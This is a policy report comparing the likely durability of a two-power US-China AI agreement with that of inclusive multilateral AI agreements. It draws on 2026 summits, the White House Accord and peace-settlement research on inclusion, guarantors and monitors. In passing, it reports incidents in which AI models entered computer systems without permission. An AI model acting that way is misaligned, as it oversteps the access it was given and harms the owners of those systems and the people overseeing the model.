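# Would an AI agreement between two powers outlast an inclusive multilateral one?

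## What is being compared, and what would it mean for an AI agreement to last?

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments, sometimes together with companies, promise to limit how they build or use the technology, or to warn one another of its dangers. Governments are working towards such agreements on two tracks. The presidents of the United States and China, where the developers of the strongest models are based, have discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. Larger groups of states have met through the United Nations, the Group of 20 (G20) large economies and a series of AI summits. In this report, a two-power agreement is one between the United States and China alone, with or without their leading AI firms. An inclusive agreement is one that many states negotiate and join, sometimes with a formal role for companies and civil society.

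Most proposals for limits concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. A model at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary in 2026. Many proposals also concern compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). Compute appeals to negotiators because it depends on chips, buildings and electricity, which, unlike ideas, inspectors can measure.

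### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China have signed no treaty on AI. They have only made a few announcements, and accounts of the earliest one conflict.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May 2026 with AI safety on the agenda. They appear not to have signed a safety pact, though some news aggregators list one among the results. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported in The Next Web that the meeting included a discussion of shared safety standards but produced no agreement and no signatures. US controls on chip exports never came up, according to the US trade representative. That is one journalist's account, but it fits the other evidence. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed the combined results of the Beijing and Washington meetings: new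 bodies for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, a longer trade truce, and an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The list doesn't include a signed safety pact, which would belong near the top. The item on communication matches what the two governments announced in September.

At the Washington summit, which ended on 26 September, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Axios (September 2026) also reported a bilateral dialogue on AI in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". CBS News saw no major breakthrough, though the analysts it cited valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Such a channel gives each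 government a way to reach the other when something goes wrong but doesn't restrict what either does, so the promise is very easy to keep. Even so, Trump sounded reluctant three days after the summit. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he told reporters, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

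The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour. Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese government spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in "The AI arms race has a new front". The most specific claim came the next day from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in a television interview covered by Reuters and carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover the choice of a single truck as a target, while the second would cover only the launch of a large operation.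 Voice of America (November 2026), in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so nobody can look up which version the presidents meant or what "involved" requires.

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem between the two countries "as long as you and I are in charge", which bears on how long any of this might last. Ng expects them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

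The most detailed commitments of the year are not between states at all. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind). The company signatories were:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
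- Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia
- Elon Musk, for xAI, now part of SpaceX

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at the state dinner for Xi a few days earlier. Zuckerberg then sent round a draft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

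The accord fills a single page. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and after release, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without anyone intending it. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards and accepted that lawmakers might one day turn the measures into law.

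Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, compared it to a constitution. It is much weaker than a constitution because it set no penalties and, at first, no dates. The companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures, as Rugaber and colleagues pointed out, so complying may require little of them. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

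Dates followed on 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Reuters quoted the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, arranged the commitments by deadline:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
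| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce how and when it will build its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring in minimum company standards that the controls must meet |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors, who will check whether it is keeping to the accord |

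The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline. The commitment in the last row is weaker than the rest, since a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has arguably kept its word. There is already one small sign that the pledges may last. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November over a personal scandal, but the company still sent representatives to the December meeting and accepted the same dates as the others.

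No Chinese company or official signed the accord. It therefore supplies, at most, the American half of a two-power agreement that includes firms.

On the inclusive side, the AI summits began in Britain in 2023 with the Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories and focused on safety. By February 2026 they had produced a New Delhi declaration that favours voluntary, industry-led measures, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The United Nations has created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the G20 has adopted *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity and industrial growth. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright at the New Delhi summit, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

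### Why peace settlements are a useful comparison

There appears to be no study of how long AI agreements last, and such a study would have little data, since the Bletchley Declaration is three years old. Researchers have dozens of peace settlements to compare, with known dates of signature and, in many cases, of collapse. These settlements also pose a similar problem, because a government and a rebel army, like two states racing to build a technology, have to rely on a rival's promises when no court or police force stands ready to enforce them. Peace researchers also have a counterpart to the two-power agreement, the elite pact, which only the leaders of the strongest parties make. This report uses three of their other terms throughout.

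A *commitment problem* exists when each side would gain if both kept an agreement, but neither can be sure that the other will. For example, a rebel army may be offered cabinet seats in December if it hands in its weapons in June. Once the rebels disarm, they cannot make the government deliver. Knowing this, they keep their weapons, and the war goes on although both sides would have preferred the deal. An AI agreement can have the same problem. If the United States and China both promise to stop training above some limit, the one that keeps its promise may find a year later that the other did not and is too far ahead to catch. The usual remedy is verification, meaning methods for checking each other's compliance.

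A *spoiler* is a party that believes an agreement threatens its interests and acts to wreck it. In August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, a republican splinter group that rejected the peace process exploded a car bomb in the town of Omagh and killed 29 people. The agreement survived, so a party can be a spoiler without succeeding. The political scientist Stephen Stedman, who gave the term its standard meaning in 1997, applied it only to parties that use violence. That condition is too narrow for AI, because a company could peacefully undo a limit on dangerous models by releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

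A *guarantor* is an outside party that promises to enforce an agreement and is able to. After the Dayton agreement ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, NATO sent about 60,000 troops to enforce the agreement's military terms. It is hard to name an outside party that could enforce an agreement on both the United States and China.

Two weaknesses in the comparison affect what one can conclude from it. First, the collapse of a peace settlement is obvious because fighting resumes, but a state may break a limit on AI training in a data centre that looks like any other, and its rival may learn of the breach years later or never. Second, the parties to a civil war usually have to end up inside one state with one army, while the United States and China would remain separate and fully armed under any agreement. That removes the most dangerous moment in many peace processes, the disarming of one side, but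 it also leaves each power free to abandon the agreement. For both reasons, the explanations of why promises fail should apply to AI better than the figures for how many years they last.

### Three meanings of "last"

People who say that an agreement lasted may mean that its text stayed in force, that the signatories complied with it, or that the desired result held. These usually go together, so people don't distinguish them in ordinary speech. With an AI agreement, some could soon stop being true while others remained true.

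Consider an invented case. In January 2027 the United States and China sign a ten-year agreement. Its purpose is to keep out of general circulation any model able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Their scientists estimate that training such a model takes 10²⁷ operations, so both governments promise that nobody on their territory will use that much compute in a training run, and each admits the other's inspectors to its largest data centres. Suppose too that training methods improve steadily, so that the compute needed for any given ability halves every year. (The rate is made up for the example. The direction is real.)

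By January 2030, training the same model takes an eighth of the original compute, or 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. A company in a third country, whose government did not sign the agreement, rents the necessary chips, trains the model and publishes its parameters. The agreement is still in force with seven years to run, and neither signatory has exceeded the limit, but anyone with a suitable computer can now get the help that the two governments set out to deny them.

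Even a firm in one of the two countries, in California or Hangzhou, could have built the model in January 2028 without breaching the agreement, because by then it needed only 5 × 10²⁶ operations, half the limit.

An agreement's result can also outlast its text. Suppose that a new American president withdraws in 2029, before anyone has built the model, and the agreement ends. By then, developers in both countries and the few capable firms elsewhere routinely remove pathogen research from their training data, because none of them wants to be the company that helped start an epidemic. Nobody releases such a model for another fifteen years. Alternatively, suppose that one power trains the model in an undeclared data centre and locks it away. The text remains in force and the public is no worse off for now, but the promise is broken, and if the other power finds out, the text and the result may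 fail too.

*Signatory durability* is how long the signatories keep their promises to one another. *Overall durability* is how long the agreement's intended result lasts, taking into account what outsiders do as well. In the invented case, signatory durability was perfect, but overall durability was at most three years.

The agreements of 2026 show the difference. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no text that could stay in force, and compliance with it would be hard to judge while its two versions differ. The White House Accord is easier to assess, since anyone will be able to ask in February whether the companies hired auditors and set standards on time. But the accord followed a series of incidents in which models entered systems without permission; according to Mascellino, Anthropic alone had reported four. A company could meet every deadline in the table and still have another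 such incident afterwards.

The choice of meaning also affects which kind of agreement looks more durable. Under the two-power agreement, the model built by the company in the third country breaches nothing, because its government never joined, and the signatories remain in full compliance. Had that government been a member of an inclusive agreement with the same limit, adjusted each year for better training methods, the same model would have counted as a violation. The world would be equally dangerous in both cases, but the inclusive agreement would look less durable. An inclusive agreement has more members who could break their promises, so it will tend to score worse on signatory durability even where it does no worse at securing the result.

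Overall durability is therefore the fairer measure for comparing the two, but it is also the hardest to observe. Judging when a treaty stopped achieving its purpose takes judgement and often hindsight, whereas historians can date a withdrawal to the day.

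## Do peace settlements that include more parties last longer?

Peace researchers long assumed that settlements last longer when they include more parties. They reasoned that an armed group with no share in a settlement has little to lose by wrecking it, so mediators should try to get every group to sign, even though talks with many parties are harder to finish. The political scientist Roy Licklider gave that advice in 2001 and warned against easy deals with moderates. Support for the assumption came from case studies until Nilsson (2008) tested it on a large set of agreements in *Partial Peace*. She found that when some rebels stay outside an agreement, the government and the rebels who signed are about as likely to keep peace with each other as when every group signs, but the country as a whole is more likely to see fighting.

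### Leaving out an armed group

Nilsson studied 82 agreements from 40 internal conflicts between 1989 and 2004. Her data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts a government and a rebel group as fighting in any year when battles between them kill at least 25 people. Some conflicts had many agreements (Chad had nine) and others only one.

She timed each agreement in two ways. Signatory peace lasts until the government again fights a group that signed. Overall peace lasts until it fights any of the war's rebel groups, whether or not they signed. In Colombia, the government signed an agreement with a guerrilla army called the EPL in 1991, while two others, FARC and the ELN, kept fighting. Signatory peace there lasted 13 years, but overall peace lasted less than a year. The two measures correspond closely to signatory durability and overall durability in an AI agreement.

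Nilsson compared agreements using a Cox model, a standard statistical method for data on how long things last. It compares the risk that one kind of agreement breaks down at any given moment with the risk for another kind. It also accounts for other differences, such as how long and deadly the war was, whether peacekeepers were present, and whether the agreement shared out power. The result is a hazard ratio, where 1 means equal risk, 1.5 means 50% higher risk, and 0.7 means 30% lower risk. The risk can change over time, but the model assumes that the ratio stays the same.

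A hazard ratio compares the risk of collapse at a given time, and is easy to misread as a difference in the share of agreements that survive. *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane, 2019) reports that 58% of 216 agreements signed between 1975 and 2011 ended the violence for at least five years. If the risk of collapse is the same every year, about 10% of the surviving agreements must fail each year, because 0.897^5 is about 0.58. If the risk is 84% higher, about 18% fail each year, and about 37% (0.58^1.84) survive five years. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 58% is an average over agreements of every kind and the actual risk may be greatest early on.

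Nilsson reports that in wars with several rebel groups, overall peace was 84% more likely to break down when the deal left out at least one of them. Peace among the signatories was 25% less likely to break down when a group was left out, but that difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Whether most of the groups or only a few had signed also made no significant difference.

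Nilsson then looked at each pairing of a government with one rebel group. A group outside the deal was twice as likely to be fighting afterwards as a group that had signed. She roughly estimated that a signatory could expect about eight years of peace, compared with about two for an outsider. The outsiders' fighting had almost no effect on whether signatories returned to war (a ratio of 1.05, where 1 means no effect).

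She attributes this to foresight. Signatories know which groups have stayed out and can expect most of them to keep fighting, because a group that has failed to reach a deal usually still hopes to win more by war. They take this into account before they sign. In 1991, the EPL's commanders could see that the government would still be at war with FARC after they signed, so the continued fighting gave them no new reason to take up arms again. Similarly, three rebel groups in Burundi that signed in 2000 did not go back to war, although two others fought on.

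### How firm the 2008 results are

The lack of a significant effect does not prove that exclusion does no harm to the signatories' promises. Peace between signatories broke down only 29 times in the data, which is few cases for detecting a difference. The published ratio of 0.75 and its test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values consistent with the data) of about 0.4 to 1.4. Leaving a group out could therefore cut the signatories' risk by more than half or raise it by more than a third. For outsiders who actually fight, the interval is about 0.4 to 2.7, so their violence could double the signatories' risk and a sample of this size might miss it.

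The 84% figure is also fragile. When Nilsson controlled for the number of warring parties, the effect of exclusion had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant. This matters because a war with six rebel groups is more likely than one with two to produce a deal that leaves someone out, and also more likely to lead to further fighting, whatever the deal says. Nilsson prefers her main model because it separates out two-party wars, where every agreement is inclusive by definition. That is a sound reason, but the number of parties may still explain some of the 84%.

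Some of the 84% also follows from the way she measures peace. FARC had never stopped fighting, so it did not return to war after 1991. When a deal leaves out a group that goes on fighting, she counts overall peace as ending almost at once, even if the deal made nothing worse. The figure therefore shows that partial deals leave wars partly unfinished, but not that they provoke new violence or that an inclusive deal was available instead.

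Another difficulty is that a signatory may keep a deal partly because the members most likely to break it have left, as happened in the Philippines. Nilsson cites the government's 1996 settlement with the Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF) as a peace that held while two other groups, the MILF and Abu Sayyaf, fought on. But many MNLF members resented their leaders for monopolising the benefits. Large numbers defected to the MILF and Abu Sayyaf, and two new splinter groups formed (Duursma and Fliervoet 2020). Nilsson acknowledges that an MNLF faction fought, but treats the MNLF itself as faithful to the deal. *Peace for our time*, a study of what follows power-sharing deals, describes a more general pattern in which the government and the rebel signatories often stop fighting each other while excluded groups, splinter factions and new movements fight on.

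### Giving unarmed groups a role

Negotiators include rebel groups in a settlement because those groups can restart the war. The argument for including churches, trade unions, women's organisations and human rights groups, which cannot, is that they can persuade the public that the settlement is legitimate and that they know how its terms will work in a particular town or valley. Their support also shows the fighters that few people want more war.

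*Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson, 2012) was the first statistical study of civil society groups in peace agreements, and it found that agreements that included them lasted longer. According to a summary published by Conciliation Resources, 28 of the 83 agreements signed between 1989 and 2004 included civil society in some way, and in those the risk that peace would break down among the signatories was 64% lower. Assuming the 58% benchmark and a constant yearly risk again, a risk 64% lower would leave about 82% of agreements standing after five years. That isn't directly comparable with the 37% from Nilsson's earlier study, because the 64% is for peace among signatories and the 84% is for peace overall. The comparisons behind them also differ, since one is about unarmed groups and the other about rebel armies.

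Of the 28 agreements, 22 also included political parties, and peace held best when both groups were included. The effect on overall peace was especially strong in undemocratic countries, perhaps because people there have fewer other ways to influence a settlement.

Kane, who has worked on mediation for the United Nations, objects that Nilsson counted an agreement as inclusive if civil society groups took part in the talks or if the text gave them a role afterwards. A trade union that took part in two years of talks therefore counts the same as one that first appears in a clause about handing out relief supplies. If only one of these roles helps, the 64% averages the effects of a useful role and a useless one, and a mediator cannot tell from it which to copy.

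Later work points to the role that included groups play after an agreement is signed. *Justice Matters* (Druckman and Wagner, 2019) found, across fifty peace agreements, that fair procedure in the talks predicts lasting peace. *Let the people speak!* (Cuhadar and Druckman, 2024) used the same agreements and added various forms of civil society inclusion to the earlier model step by step. Only inclusive commissions improved the prediction. These are bodies with civil society members that carry work on after the signing, such as a panel that monitors the ceasefire or reviews the constitution. Cuhadar and Druckman suggest that commissions work because they connect negotiation to implementation, so that people who took part in one still have a say in the other.

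*Can inclusive processes work* (2021), a briefing by the research organisation Inclusive Peace, partly fits this. It says that foreign governments give most of their attention to the negotiations, and that many gains from inclusive talks then disappear during implementation. It also says that successful cases always combined several forms of inclusion. That doesn't contradict Cuhadar and Druckman, but it is weaker evidence, because failed processes may have combined several forms too.

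A commission is not enough on its own. According to IPSA's *IPSR Special Issue* (2025), whether it contributes or stays symbolic depends on who sits on it, what it may do and when it starts work. The November 2025 issue of the *International Political Science Review*, much of which covers commissions, compares Liberia's peace efforts of 1990 to 1996 with its 2003 settlement.

Other recent research looks at combinations of conditions rather than single ones. *Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems* (Kumek, Duran and Çiçek, 2026) followed 34 comprehensive agreements for fifteen years after signature, and half succeeded. It found that several different combinations of five conditions (power-sharing, justice for past crimes, reform of institutions, international help and actual implementation) were sufficient for success. The number of parties is not among the five. The main parties signed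 all 34 agreements, so the study cannot show how deals without their signatures fare, but it suggests that inclusive settlements differ a great deal in how well they are built.

### The women who signed

The largest effect in this literature comes from a small group of agreements with women among the signatories. Krause, Krause and Bränfors (2018), in *Women's Participation in Peace Negotiations and the Durability of Peace*, examined 82 agreements in 42 conflicts between 1989 and 2011. Women representing a government, a rebel group or civil society had signed 13 of them, in six peace processes: El Salvador, Guatemala, Northern Ireland, Papua New Guinea, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia. The hazard ratios for these agreements are between 0.05 and 0.10, which means their risk of collapse was 90 to 95% lower. Without statistical controls, the chance that fighting had not resumed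 after twenty years was about 70% where women had signed and about 25% where they had not.

Krause and colleagues attribute this to the links between the women at the table and women's groups outside it. In Northern Ireland, the Women's Coalition held monthly meetings to report on the talks and then campaigned for the agreement in the referendum. In Liberia, activists barricaded the negotiators when the talks stalled, and when disarmament later stalled, they travelled to the camps and persuaded fighters to give up their weapons. Comprehensive agreements with women among the signatories were also implemented more fully, with a median of 89% of their terms carried out after ten years, against 77% for the others.

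The mechanism is believable, but the estimated effect is implausibly large. Applied to the 58% benchmark, those ratios imply that about 95% or more of agreements would last five years, and hardly any kind of arrangement between former enemies lasts that reliably. The estimate rests on six processes, so a single relapse would change it a great deal. Papua New Guinea also fits the explanation poorly, because its only female delegate, Ruby Miringka, had little influence on the content of the agreement.

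The same study weakens the case for including civil society in general. When Krause and colleagues added a measure of whether the agreement's text provided for civil society, the ratio was 0.90 and not significant. With all their controls included at once, civil society was associated with a shorter peace. Their measure depends on the wording of the text, and their outcome includes fighting by armed groups that did not sign, so this is not a direct repeat of Nilsson's test. Still, the effect disappears with slightly different measures, which is a reason to have less confidence in the 64% figure.

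### What extra parties cost

The comparisons so far cover only agreements that were reached. The evidence on negotiations that failed to produce one favours fewer parties.

Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, collected data on every party to each civil war since the Second World War. He found that wars last longer when they involve more "veto players", meaning actors whose approval a settlement needs. He argues that more veto players leave fewer deals that all of them would accept, and that each knows less about what the others want and could achieve by fighting. Alliances also shift during the talks, and each party has an incentive to hold out because the last to sign can demand the most.

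A hypothetical AI agreement shows how adding a party can shrink the range of acceptable deals. Suppose the United States would accept any cap on training runs between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, and China any cap between 5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁷. They can settle anywhere from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. If a third country joins whose companies are behind and want room to catch up, it might refuse any cap below 2 × 10²⁷, and then no cap would satisfy all three. Unless somebody offers the newcomer something else in exchange, adding a party with a veto can only narrow the range.

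Cunningham (2011), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*, estimates that a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. He gives the example of Rwanda, where the war had two sides, who began negotiating early and signed an agreement that could have ended it. In neighbouring Burundi, the fighting went on for years before any talks, and the talks then took a decade to bring in all the significant rebel groups.

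Later events in Rwanda complicate the lesson. The two sides signed in August 1993, and in April 1994 Hutu extremists who rejected the deal began the genocide of the Tutsi. Having few parties made the agreement easier to reach but did nothing to restrain the people who wanted it to fail.

Peace is also shorter after wars with more veto players, according to Cunningham's *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*. This finding concerns the number of parties to the war rather than to the agreement, and it strengthens the doubt over Nilsson's 84%. If having many armed groups shortens peace by itself, some of the effect that her main model attributes to exclusion may come from the number of groups.

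Mediators sometimes press a reluctant party to sign, and that party may then be less likely to keep the agreement. In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) argued that whether a ceasefire lasts depends only partly on strong terms. They argued that a ceasefire is more likely to fail if outsiders forced it on the combatants, because its terms reflect the outsiders' wishes and not what each side believes it could win. Once the pressure eases, the dissatisfied side has a reason to challenge the terms. Nilsson suggests that such pressure may explain why, in her sample, signatories of all-inclusive deals did slightly worse, if anything, than signatories of partial ones.

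The kind of outside pressure seems to matter. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, studied ceasefires that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure made no difference in the long run, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Diplomatic pressure can only get a reluctant party to sign, but an outside power willing to use force can hold that party to the agreement for years.

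### Whether inclusive deals would have lasted anyway

All these studies are observational, and inclusion may be more common where peace was likely anyway. A government that feels safe can invite churches and trade unions at little risk, while one that expects to return to war soon may see no point.

An invented example shows how much it could matter if civil society is included more often in easy cases. Suppose there are 200 peace processes, 100 easy and 100 hard. Settlements fail in 10% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, whether or not civil society has a role. Civil society has a role in 40 of the easy cases and 10 of the hard ones. Of those 50 inclusive settlements, 4 easy and 6 hard ones fail, or 20%. Of the other 150, 6 easy and 54 hard ones fail, or 40%. A researcher who could not tell easy cases from hard ones would conclude that civil society halves the risk of failure.

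Researchers try to separate easy cases from hard ones by controlling for what they can measure, such as the number of deaths and the level of economic development. Nilsson's result on civil society holds after such controls. But researchers cannot measure how badly each commander wanted to stop fighting, and that may matter most. Pechenkina matched ceasefires that were alike except for outside pressure, and her results held. Krause and colleagues had too few cases for advanced tests, so they examined their six peace processes one by one. They found that women had entered the talks by different routes (as rebels, officials or activists) and concluded that selection is unlikely to explain the whole result.

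The bias can also run the other way. If mediators bring in more participants when talks are in trouble, inclusive settlements will include a disproportionate number of hard cases, and the studies will understate the benefit of inclusion. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger. *Impact of civil society on peace agreements* (Nilsson 2026), a literature review, still lists why some peace processes include civil society as a question that needs more research.

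Comprehensive agreements have also become less common as mediators turn to local talks on particular issues, according to *Disaggregated mediation* (2025), so there are fewer new cases to study. The statistics mainly cover settlements from the 1990s and 2000s, when many outside powers were ready to send troops and money, and a larger sample from the present decade may never exist.

### From rebel groups to governments

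Walter found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 20% of civil wars. She attributes the difference to the commitment problem that arises when one side must disarm, which neither the United States nor China would have to do under an AI agreement.

Nilsson's reasoning about foresight should also apply to states, because it doesn't depend on the parties living in one country. American and Chinese negotiators would know which other states have capable developers and could allow for them in the terms, but they could less easily allow for a company that nobody has founded yet. Nilsson's main analysis includes only groups that had fought before the agreement. When she added groups that emerged later, she tested only their effect on overall peace, not on whether the signatories kept their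 promises to each other. That untested effect may often matter in AI, where a new developer can emerge within two years.

Her definition of an excluded party also has to be adapted to AI. Every group in her data had already shown that it could fight a war. Most of the 193 members of the United Nations have no company that could train a frontier model, so leaving them out of an agreement would be like leaving an unarmed village out of a ceasefire. If the analogy holds, overall durability depends much more on getting the signatures of the few states whose developers could undo the agreement than on how many states join.

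Cunningham's warning applies only to parties that can block a settlement, not to everyone present. A conference that decides by consensus gives every delegation a veto, including those from states with no AI industry, which would not otherwise have one. A conference that lets willing states go ahead without the rest avoids most of this problem.

The risk that states join only under pressure applies mainly to the inclusive agreement. No outside power can easily force the United States or China to sign, but either can pressure smaller states, as the United States did when it pushed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chip-making equipment. Governments that join an AI treaty under pressure may comply only while the pressure lasts.

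The civil society findings apply least well to AI agreements. Churches and women's groups in a war zone can talk to the fighters' families and visit the camps, but it is hard to name a group with similar access to a Chinese or American AI laboratory. The finding about commissions looks more useful because it concerns who monitors an agreement after it is signed. Outside auditors and committees of independent directors do similar work under the White House Accord, although each company hires its own auditor.

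One feature of civil wars makes partial deals look safer than they would be in AI. When the Colombian government made peace with the EPL, it kept its army and could still use it against FARC. A limit on AI training would restrict how both powers could respond to everyone, not only to each other. If a company in a third country trained a model stronger than the limit allows, the United States and China could not train a stronger one without breaking their agreement. The Colombian government never had to choose between its agreement with the EPL and its war with FARC, so Nilsson's reassuring result about signatories comes from cases in which the deal was much easier to keep.

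## Can two rivals keep an agreement that no outsider enforces?

Between 1940 and 1990, the two sides in a civil war often reached an agreement and then went back to fighting. Walter attributes this to the commitment problem and sees one dependable remedy, an outside power that promises to protect both sides while they carry out the terms. No such power exists for the United States and China. If states need a guarantor as badly as the sides in a civil war do, any AI agreement between the two would be at risk from the start. Adding more signatories would not help much, because none of them could protect either power from the other.

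### Why civil wars needed a guarantor

Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. In 17 of them the two sides held serious talks, and all but one of those talks produced at least a ceasefire accord. She counted a settlement as successful if the sides had genuinely bargained over it, the opposition survived as an organisation, and the war stayed over for at least five years. Eight settlements passed. She then graded the promises of protection that outside states had made:

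| Guarantee | What the outside state did | Wars | Ended in a successful settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 35 | 2 |
| Weak | Its leader or an envoy publicly promised to intervene | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | It sent at least 500 soldiers | 3 | 3 |
| Strong | It sent at least 10,000 soldiers | 2 | 2 |

Of the 35 wars without a guarantee, 24 never reached serious talks, so the fairer comparison covers only the 17 wars that did, six with a guarantee and 11 without. All six guaranteed settlements held, compared with two of the 11 other attempts. If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six would be among the eight successes would be about 1 in 440, so luck is a poor explanation.

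The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit Walter's theory. Bands of armed peasants and hired tribesmen had done most of the fighting, so neither side had an organised army ready for a surprise attack once the other relaxed. One of the successes, the Lebanese agreement of 1976, fits less well. Walter counts this agreement, which Syria backed with 30,000 troops, as a lasting settlement, but historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990.

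A more serious objection is that outside states may send troops mainly where peace was already likely. Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, replied that settlements would then have gone ahead whether or not the troops arrived, and they did not. In Chad in 1979, the factions formed a government of national unity and began to withdraw from the capital. The expected African peacekeepers failed to arrive on schedule, the factions carried out none of the other terms, and the government collapsed within months. In Uganda in 1985, the parties signed an accord and asked four countries for peacekeepers. Britain and Canada declined, no country sent any, and the accord failed.

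She also found no sign that outsiders could tell promising wars from hopeless ones. They sent troops after wars of varying length and bloodiness, and stayed away from five of the thirteen wars in which the parties had signed a settlement.

Chad is her best case, because the factions had already begun to comply when the peacekeepers failed to come. Uganda is weaker evidence, since Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected the accord to fail. Her reply therefore weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. Kane lists six later studies that also link outside guarantees to longer peace.

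The period Walter studied may make guarantees look more necessary than they always are. Howard and Stark (2017) point out in *How Civil Wars End* that civil wars in the 1990s usually ended in negotiated settlements, whereas most earlier ones ended in the defeat of one side. They attribute the change to international norms about how such wars ought to end.

### What kept the peace between states

Walter never argued that states need a guarantor in the same way, since a treaty does not require them to merge their armies. A state can watch the other side and punish a breach by cutting off trade. If the other side cheats, she argues, a well-defended state is no worse off than before it signed.

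That is only partly true of AI. A country that pauses training keeps its chips, engineers and existing models, so it can start again, but it cannot get back the months in which a rival kept going. Walter found that former enemies felt safer when each could keep some weapons in plain view than when both had to disarm completely. By the same reasoning, an AI limit that lets each power keep its chips, idle but counted, should be easier to maintain than one that requires scrapping them.

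The best evidence on states comes from Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003). She tested the sceptical view that a ceasefire only reflects how much each side wants to fight, so its clauses make no difference. She studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997, controlling for how decisive the victory was, how costly the war had been and how evenly matched the sides were. Peace lasted longer where outsiders gave an explicit guarantee, where they sent monitors or peacekeepers, where a demilitarised zone separated the armies, and where there were joint commissions for settling disputes. According to Kane, she found no comparable effect for limits on arms.

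That last result is discouraging but indirect evidence about a cap on AI training, which resembles an arms limit much more than a demilitarised zone. Fortna measured whether war resumed, not whether the parties respected the limits, and peace can last even when they don't. The Korean armistice of July 1953, which American and Chinese commanders both signed, barred either side from bringing in new kinds of weapons. The American-led command accused the North of doing so, halted the neutral inspections in 1956 and renounced the weapons clause in 1957. The armistice has still held for more than seventy years. An AI agreement would be harder to sustain after such a loss, because the limit would be most of what the two sides had agreed.

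Fortna (2004), in *Interstate Peacekeeping*, looked more closely at the 34 ceasefires to which international bodies had sent monitors or troops. Unarmed monitors cut the risk of another war by 85% and armed forces by 90%, once she allowed for the fact that peacekeepers tend to go where the war ended in a draw, and draws are fragile. The size of the mission made no difference. Without that adjustment, peacekeepers seem to do harm, because war resumed in more than half of the cases with them and in only a fifth of those without.

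If the risk of renewed war without monitors were 10% a year, a reduction of that size would raise the share of ceasefires that survive ten years from about 35% to about 86%. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the effect changes direction when she adds the statistical controls, only 21 of the ceasefires broke down, and 19 of the 48 belong to the Arab-Israeli conflict.

A few unarmed observers cannot stop an army, but Fortna argues that they help by acting as referees. When shooting breaks out along a ceasefire line, each government blames the other, and an observer can report who started it. Complaining to the observers also gives a leader a response between doing nothing and shooting back. A government's agreement to let observers in is also evidence of its intentions, because a government that plans to attack has more reason to keep them out.

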